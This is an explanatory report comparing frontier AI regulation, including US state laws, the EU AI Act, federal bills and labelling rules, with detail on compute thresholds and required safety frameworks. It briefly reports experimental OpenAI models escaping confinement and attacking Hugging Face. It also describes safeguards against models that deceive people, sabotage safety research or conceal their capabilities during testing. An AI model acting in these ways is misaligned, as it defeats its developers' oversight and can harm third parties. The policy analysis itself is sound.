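# Mandatory safety frameworks and AI-content labelling: how the main proposals for regulating frontier AI developers compare

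## What governments are trying to regulate, and the laws and bills so far

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, bills and voluntary commitments that govern companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. Almost all of it dates from 2023 or later. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the European Union has a broader one. The US Congress has several bills and drafts before it but has passed none. A second set of rules, which China and the EU have developed furthest, requires marks and notices that show when a picture, recording or text came from an AI system.

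A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers mostly use training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) compares the three American state laws and reports that all three define a frontier model as a "foundation model" whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model learns from a broad data set, produces general output and adapts to a wide range of tasks.

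Only about five companies work on that scale, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). With so few to watch, the Institute points out, government staff might assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. Five companies also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing office in the US Commerce Department, examine their models before release: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study of frontier AI rules up to June 2026. KPMG expects that many more companies and models could cross the legal thresholds by 2030.

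### The two worries

The frontier laws are meant to prevent severe harm, which the American texts call catastrophic risk. The three state laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft. An ordinary software failure does not count, however much damage it causes. The EU's concept of risk is wider. According to CSIS, it includes large-scale manipulation, violations of rights, disruption of infrastructure and environmental harm.

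The other worry is deception about where content comes from. An AI system can imitate a candidate's voice or produce a photograph of an event that never happened, and people may have no way of telling that it came from AI. This doesn't require a frontier model, so labelling rules apply to many more companies than frontier rules do, including social media platforms.

Several American bills instead target particular uses of such content. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban distributing materially deceptive AI audio or video about federal candidates with intent to influence an election. It also lists a bill from Senator Richard Durbin, which the Senate passed on 13 January 2026, that would let victims of sexually explicit digital forgeries sue the people who make or spread them. Neither bill would help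 viewers tell whether an ordinary picture is real. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn comes closer to doing so. According to PYMNTS, it includes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for standards on provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and how it changed.

### The tools

Legislators have used a fairly small set of tools. A safety framework is a developer's written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer follows those rules. An incident report notifies a public authority of a dangerous event, such as the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Under licensing, a developer needs the state's permission before training or releasing a model. An emergency order suspends or restricts a model that would otherwise be lawful to run. A company may be fined for breaching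 any of these duties.

Rules for AI-generated content use two tools, marking and labelling. Marking adds a machine-readable signal to the content, such as a watermark or signed metadata. A label is a notice that people can see or hear. A file can have one without the other. EU law requires the company that supplies the AI system to mark content, and the person or organization that uses the system to label it.

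### From licensing calls to the first state laws

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models. That same year, EU negotiators rewrote their draft AI Act to cover generative systems, and governments met in the UK for the first AI Safety Summit. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced the compute threshold that American bills have used since. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No American legislature has enacted a general licensing requirement for frontier models.

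Governments first obtained promises from AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and no authority can penalize a company for breaking its promises. CSIS places the commitments among the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compares (the other is a proposal by Anthropic) and suspects that they are light because of weeks of negotiation with the companies. The published safety framework, the central promise at Seoul, still appears in every law and bill in that comparison.

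California tried to go much further in the same year. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on developers, the companies that supply them with computing power, and auditors. Its "kill switch" provision would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He commissioned an expert report, which came out in June 2025 and emphasized transparency.

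Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It still uses training compute to determine which models it covers, so the objection in the veto message cannot fully explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The burden on companies had also changed a great deal. For example, SB 53 does not require a kill switch. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law requires developers to publish a safety framework and review it every year, publish a report with each new or modified model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

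New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was also cut back before it became law, losing a requirement to use outside evaluators. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that, according to KPMG, brought many of its provisions into line with California's. The same evaluator requirement was added to California's SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text. Illinois then enacted the requirement in SB 315, which became law in July 2026, with audits to start in 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, as The Paypers (November 2026) reports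 in *New York RAISE Act*.

CSIS concludes from this history that the most burdensome state proposals have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law. That fits California and New York well but Illinois less well, since its legislature adopted the duty that the other two had removed. The pattern is also based on a handful of states.

### Europe and China

The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Two voluntary codes of practice add detail. The code for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025 and has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. The other code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content. The Commission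 published a first draft of it in December 2025 and scheduled the final text for mid-2026.

China moved earlier on labelling. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued their Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025. The measures have been in force since 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and machine-readable marks. The nearest US equivalent is SB 942, a 2024 California statute that partly concerns watermarks.

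### The turn in Washington

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration's main goal on state AI laws was to get rid of them. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law.

In April, Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across the major operating systems by itself. The White House began to consider a government review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a process in which models would go out only after "they've been proven safe". The order President Trump issued in June was much weaker and set up only a voluntary scheme for early government access. In practice the government went further than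 the order, using export controls on 12 June to bar non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026).

At about the same time, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in Congress. The draft would give CAISI a basis in statute, according to Obernolte's office. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that the draft's duties for frontier developers closely track the three state laws. In exchange, the draft would impose a three-year preemption of state laws on model development. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the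 plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would also affect AI-content labelling by overriding the watermarking part of SB 942, according to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call.

The frontier provisions soon became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) reported that the bill was drawn from the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes published frameworks, audits, incident reports and a power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

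The proposal for that last power came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their confinement, in an incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to take emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). CSIS's survey up to June had found that the kill switch lost support after SB 1047, but that finding was out of date within weeks, at least in Congress. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, also wanted to add containment rules to that bill and pushed for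 a committee session on it in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

In September, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were already working on a bipartisan draft bill. Sources cited in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) described it as the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Companies and advocacy groups had the text, but it was not public. The negotiators were discussing a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. They were also discussing government auditors and a role for federal courts in blocking unsafe models. *US senators weigh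 requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) also reported the main obstacle, President Trump's statement that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a new law.

Among other senators, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, Josh Hawley had a safety bill and John Kennedy was preparing a separate kill switch bill. In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of these plans. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that talks on the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft had stalled by 29 September.

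A revised text of the FRONTIER Act appeared in the House in November, after the midterm elections. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act, but had yet to release the bill text. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states may exceed with stronger protections. The FRONTIER Act as introduced, by contrast, would stop states from imposing new duties of the same kind.

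| Instrument | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Enacted; takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Adopted June 2024 | In force since August 2024; duties apply in stages |
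| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | Voluntary; in use |
| EU code of practice on marking and labelling | First draft December 2025 | Voluntary; final text scheduled for mid-2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Issued March 2025 | In force since 1 September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft; frontier provisions reused in the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Pending in the House; not law |
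| FRONTIER Act, revised text | November 2026 | Proposed revision; not law |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced July 2026 | Pending in the House; not law |
| Senate draft (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | In circulation by September 2026 | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline of 19 November 2026 | Outline only; bill text to follow |

Any American bill in the table that has not passed by the time a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the next Congress, and one senator proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent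 of Americans favoured safety guardrails for AI, though the question was too broad to show which of these bills they would choose.

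## Which developers and models the rules cover

Frontier AI laws determine which companies they regulate using thresholds for a model's training compute and its developer's revenue or spending. The EU uses only the compute threshold. In the American texts, compute determines whether a company has any duties, and revenue or spending determines whether it has the heavier ones, such as publishing a safety framework.

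### Estimating training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D for the common kind of large language model. C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) that the model processes during training. The formula multiplies by 6 because, for each parameter and each token, the computer performs about two operations to produce an output and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

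The other method starts from the hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission applies this to a small language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 operations. Developers may use either method, or another one, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent.

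Training a larger model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 2.4 × 10^25, operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, so its rules would cover this one. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not, because their thresholds are 10^26, roughly four times this model's training compute. A model of the same size would need more than 83 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

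The formula omits some of the work that goes into a modern model, and the texts treat that work differently. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the FRONTIER Act do the same. None of the three lists what a developer may leave out.

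Under the EU guidelines, a developer that generates private synthetic data for training must count the computation used to produce all of it, including discarded samples. The developer need not count computation used for safety tests, failed experiments, or training a larger "parent" model whose abilities it transfers to a smaller one. The same model could therefore have different computation totals under EU and California rules.

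### Model thresholds and company tests

The EU has two compute thresholds. Above 10^23 operations, the Commission will normally treat a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose, which brings basic documentation and copyright duties. Above 10^25, it presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and heavier duties apply. The European Commission's *Article 51* shows that the higher threshold was still in place after the EU amended the Act in July 2026.

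In the American states, the second step is a test of the company's revenue. California counts a developer as "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and Illinois uses the same test. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes New York's scope as nearly identical to California's, except that New York exempts universities doing academic research and covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That last condition probably excludes very little, since the three laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

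The two upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, both combine revenue with spending on AI development, measured over the preceding 36 months. The bill text on Representative Trahan's website counts that spending however the company accounts for it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's June 2026 proposal for federal law, uses the EU's compute threshold and allows a company to be covered based on either revenue or spending.

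| Text | Training compute | Company test for the heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | Over 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | Over 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months |
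| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI-related revenue or over $1 billion in AI research and development |

A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI in the past year but has almost no revenue would earn too little to count as large under the state laws. It would easily meet the FRONTIER Act's spending requirement, but the Act would not cover it because it must also meet the revenue requirement. Anthropic's test would cover it, because spending alone is enough.

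Under the American texts, such a laboratory would still be an ordinary frontier developer if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. It would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. It would not have to publish a safety framework or, in Illinois and under the FRONTIER Act, pay for an annual audit. A laboratory with a rich parent company would not get this exemption, since the American tests count affiliates' revenue.

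The California legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though it conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in future. But a laboratory that spends $3 billion a year without selling anything may well be at the frontier already, so this reason for the exemption does not really apply to it.

Some bills also set a cost threshold for the model itself. CSIS reports that SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that met both a threshold of 10^26 operations and a compute cost of at least $100 million. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would cover models that meet either threshold, so an expensive model could qualify with less compute.

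### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk virtually identical to those in the other two state laws. The harm has to come from a single incident, so a series of smaller thefts could total far more than $1 billion and still fall outside the definition.

A risk doesn't count if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, or from information that anyone could find in much the same form without a foundation model. It also doesn't count if the model was combined with other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage.

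The FRONTIER Act keeps the same thresholds for casualties and damage but changes the weapons provision. The state laws require "expert-level assistance", which Gluck considers a relatively high standard. The federal bill instead refers to assistance that is not publicly available, and it adds cyber weapons to the weapons covered. Fairly simple help could therefore meet the federal test if it were unavailable elsewhere, while expert help that repeats a public textbook probably would not.

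The four risks in Anthropic's proposal are biological risk, cyber risk, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could amplify the other three. None of the American definitions mentions automated research, but all of them include chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which are not among Anthropic's four.

The EU defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the many products built on one model. A European Commission web page on the guidelines also gives loss of control over the model as an example. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of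 financial damage. A model that discriminated against millions of job applicants could qualify, although no American text would treat that as catastrophic.

The American texts use compute and money thresholds to decide whether a company is covered, and their definition of catastrophic risk determines what a covered company must guard against. In the EU, by contrast, "systemic risk" is the legal status that triggers the heavier duties, and the threshold of 10^25 operations only creates a presumption that a model has that status.

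A provider can contest that presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It must show that the model does not match the most advanced ones or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The provider's duties continue in the meantime, and the Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* sets out the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data. SB 53 once had a similar but weaker provision. According to CSIS, it would have had the state's attorney general report to the legislature on dangerous smaller developers, but the legislature dropped it.

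### Compute as a proxy for danger

Legislators use the number of operations because it is convenient, not because anyone thinks it is dangerous in itself. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* argues that training compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to measure and verify, and that a threshold based on it spares small developers who could never afford so much. A company also knows before a large training run whether it will cross a threshold, because it has to reserve its chips in advance. Caputo (2025) adds that scaling laws, the regular relationship between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model, have let governments roughly predict what was coming, but he sees growing evidence that this is ceasing to work.

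Cheaper training weakens the proxy in two opposite ways. When chips become cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and the law covers models that are no longer near the frontier. When training methods improve, a developer can get the same capability from fewer operations, and the law fails to cover models it was meant to cover. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million, made American legislators worry about the second problem. CSIS thinks a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, was written with that model in mind. The bill would cover developers that spent over $5 million in compute on a model and over $100 million on all their models within a year.

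Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a similar problem. The small model can gain much of the larger one's ability, but the EU guidelines do not count the larger model's training compute towards the small model's total. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but the legislature removed it. CSIS suggests that the tier would have become outdated anyway, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

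Computation at run time is a harder problem, because reasoning models produce better answers when they work on a question for longer, and none of that work counts as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. According to Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when a model answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. If that is possible in practice, the model would fall below even the EU's lower threshold.

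*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including run-time computation in any measure of capability. But a developer cannot know before release how much run-time computation its customers will use, so a legal threshold based on it would lose the main practical advantage of training compute, which developers can measure in advance. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Ansari would keep training thresholds as a first filter and add controls on models in use.

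Some models never reach a customer. A developer might instead use its best model to write code, run experiments or trade on financial markets. The state laws cover this fairly well, because a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training the model, even if it never releases it. Their definition of catastrophic risk also includes risks from the developer's own use, and the FRONTIER Act takes the same approach. However, developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model to third parties.

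The EU's position on unreleased models is less clear. A company becomes a provider when it places a model on the EU market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and development before that point. Yet the Commission expects to be notified before training is complete, and it treats a model as regulated from the start of its main training run. Ansari cites research by Pistillo concluding that the Act does apply to AI systems used inside a company, with narrow exceptions, but adds that the practical details of those duties remain undeveloped.

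### How many models the thresholds catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that 40 percent of it would go to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

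In April 2025 there were about 30 public models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and two with more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10^25 (90 percent interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148) by the end of 2028. Crowell & Moring cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

These are not forecasts of how many models the laws will cover, because Kumar and Manning worked from a database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, and some of the models they count will never be offered in Europe or the United States. Even the present number is uncertain. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS found three models above 10^26 in May 2026 and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Kumar and Manning had reported more a year earlier, also using Epoch AI data. The three models above 10^26 are Grok 3, Grok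 4 and GPT-4.5, all from 2025. CSIS infers that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. It is more likely that Anthropic and Google are missing because outsiders cannot estimate the compute of many recent models, as the developers do not publish enough about them.

Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep a regulator's workload steady, but a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, since a rival's larger run might raise the threshold. Models would also drop out of regulation because somebody had built a bigger one, even if they were as dangerous as before.

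### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose dropping the model threshold. In their sample wording, a law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A laboratory that spent $3 billion would be covered even if it had no revenue. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the list of models.

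Part of their argument is that training is hard to measure. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it isn't obvious whether the repeated work should count. If models learn continuously after release, all of their use might count as training. States could answer these questions differently, and a company close to a threshold would have a reason to choose the most favourable counting method. The EU guidelines have since answered some of these questions, which shows that a regulator can settle them, though the Commission needed a long annex to do so.

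Ball and Ramakrishnan's other, stronger argument is that some dangers do not belong to any single model. A company might fail to protect a secret training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models together, none of them above a threshold. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the firm. Medicines are different, they argue, because what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes that drug more dangerous.

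A pure company test would impose no duties on a small firm that cheaply produced a dangerous model, perhaps by distillation. The EU can cover such a firm by designation, but the American texts could do so only if its model passed the 10^26 threshold. The state laws already combine model-based and company-based regulation. They use a model threshold to select companies, then impose duties on the whole company, including rules on cybersecurity and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such mixed designs are possible.

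Defenders of compute thresholds reply that governments can update them, though the powers to do so vary. The Commission can amend the EU's thresholds and add other benchmarks without a new law. New York lets its regulator make rules. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department official would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The official could therefore respond if cheap chips brought too many models under the law, but covering efficient models that stay below 10^26 would take a new act of Congress.

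Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that updating the training-compute threshold is enough, because more of a model's capability comes from other sources. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities instead. That definition would target the risk directly, but a developer could not know whether the law applied to a model until it had tested the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities.

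## What a required safety framework must contain

The leading AI companies published safety frameworks before any law required them to. The California Legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that publishing them had become industry best practice, but some developers' reporting was too thin or inconsistent to protect the public. SB 53 therefore made the framework compulsory for large frontier developers, and New York and Illinois have since done the same.

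CSIS finds that four requirements recur across American and international texts: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing each model for dangerous capabilities, and taking steps to reduce the risk. Legislators agree on this list partly because it doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how safe a model must be. A company can meet all four requirements and still set its own safety standard very low.

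### From a named risk to a decision on release

A framework is essentially a set of conditional promises. The company names a risk and picks a capability level at which that risk becomes serious. It then tests each model for that level and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards for any model that reaches its "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity. These safeguards are meant to protect against the model itself going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. This is presumably because a model that can break into computers could do far more harm if it also escaped supervision.

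SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require a framework to cover the same ten topics, which Gluck sets out side by side. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk already includes weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, so the company does not choose its risks from scratch. It does choose its capability thresholds, which determine what it must do about a model that the law already covers because the model meets a separate compute threshold.

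For cyberattacks, one company might set its threshold at a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Another might set it at a model that merely speeds up a skilled hacker's work. Both would meet the requirement to describe how they define and assess their thresholds, but the same model could trigger extra safeguards at one company and go on sale without them at the other.

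The next step is testing, but Gluck notes that neither law requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. A developer might ask a model to break into a practice network, or give it real software with known flaws and count how many it finds. A high score is informative, but a low one may mean that the model lacks the skill, that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time, or that the model is concealing what it can do. Such concealment is one of the behaviours that OpenAI's safeguards are supposed to prevent.

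Testing can itself be dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came from experimental models that OpenAI was testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI that November, alleges that during experiments and training the company deliberately omits or removes protections that it builds into its released models. This is a sensible thing to do, because testers need to know what a model could do if somebody got past its protections. But it means that a model may be at its most dangerous before release, and that the test environment has to prevent the harm that safeguards would prevent later. None of the ten topics in SB 53 is specifically about confining a model under test, though the last, on catastrophic risk from a developer's own use of its models, comes closest.

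If a model crosses a threshold, the framework must explain how the company applies safeguards and how it uses third parties to judge whether those safeguards work. Typical safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts for misuse, and restricting the most capable version to customers whose identity the company has checked.

These safeguards all depend on the company keeping control of the model's weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without account monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. The framework must therefore describe how the company secures unreleased weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up this control, so its decision to release a model matters more than that of a company that sells access over the internet.

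SB 53 and RAISE require the company to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model. It must also describe the internal governance that ensures people follow the framework. The company chooses which person or committee gives final approval. Neither law bars a model's release for crossing a threshold, so any such ban comes from the company's own framework.

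Finally, the developer must publish the framework on its website and comply with it. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe what it removed where possible and keep the full version for five years. It must review the framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The laws do not require changes to make the framework stricter, so a developer can replace a promise with a weaker one if it publishes the change and gives a reason.

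### How the texts differ

SB 53 and RAISE differ only slightly. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they "approach" the ten topics, while RAISE requires them to describe how they "handle" them. Gluck thinks "handle" may suggest slightly more concern with what the company does in practice, but she doubts the difference matters much. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's approach, and its main addition is an annual outside audit. The July 2025 California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53 lists three sponsors, all advocacy groups, two of which later asked Congress for stricter rules: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action.

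Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, has much the same list. A large developer would have to publish its framework within a year of the Act becoming law or 90 days of first qualifying as large, whichever is later. The framework would have to apply to all the company's frontier models. The bill would also explicitly require the company to review its test results before using a model internally, as well as before deploying it.

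Unlike SB 53, the federal FRONTIER Act does not list applying safeguards as a separate topic, even though two of its items refer to "such mitigation" as if an earlier one had covered it. The bill's definition of a framework includes protocols to mitigate catastrophic risk, so a developer could hardly leave safeguards out. But a framework must also tie each safeguard to a threshold if it is to be more than a description of good intentions, and nothing in the list clearly requires this.

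The bill is stricter about redactions. Under section 4(f), a developer that redacts part of a published framework must send an unredacted copy to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code gives much more detail on how a company should reach its decisions. Every company that signs must assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It must also look for other risks that its model might pose.

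For each risk, the signatory defines tiers, usually in terms of what a model can do, and states in advance which tiers it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that turn out weaker than expected. It may continue with development, release or use only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also say which attackers its security defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders.

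Signatories still define their own risk tiers, so the EU chapter doesn't set government safety limits either. But under the chapter, a company that has judged a risk unacceptable can't just describe that finding and carry on, whereas an American developer could unless its own framework prohibited it.

| Part of the framework | SB 53 and RAISE | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | EU Safety and Security chapter |
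|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it | Catastrophic risk, with a broader weapons clause | Four named risks, plus others the company identifies |
| Capability thresholds | Company sets them | Company sets them, subject to federal minimum requirements | Company sets tiers and says which are acceptable |
| Release | Company describes its review | Company describes its review, including before internal use | Company may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable |
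| Security of weights | Company describes its practices | Company describes its practices | Company states which attackers it must withstand |
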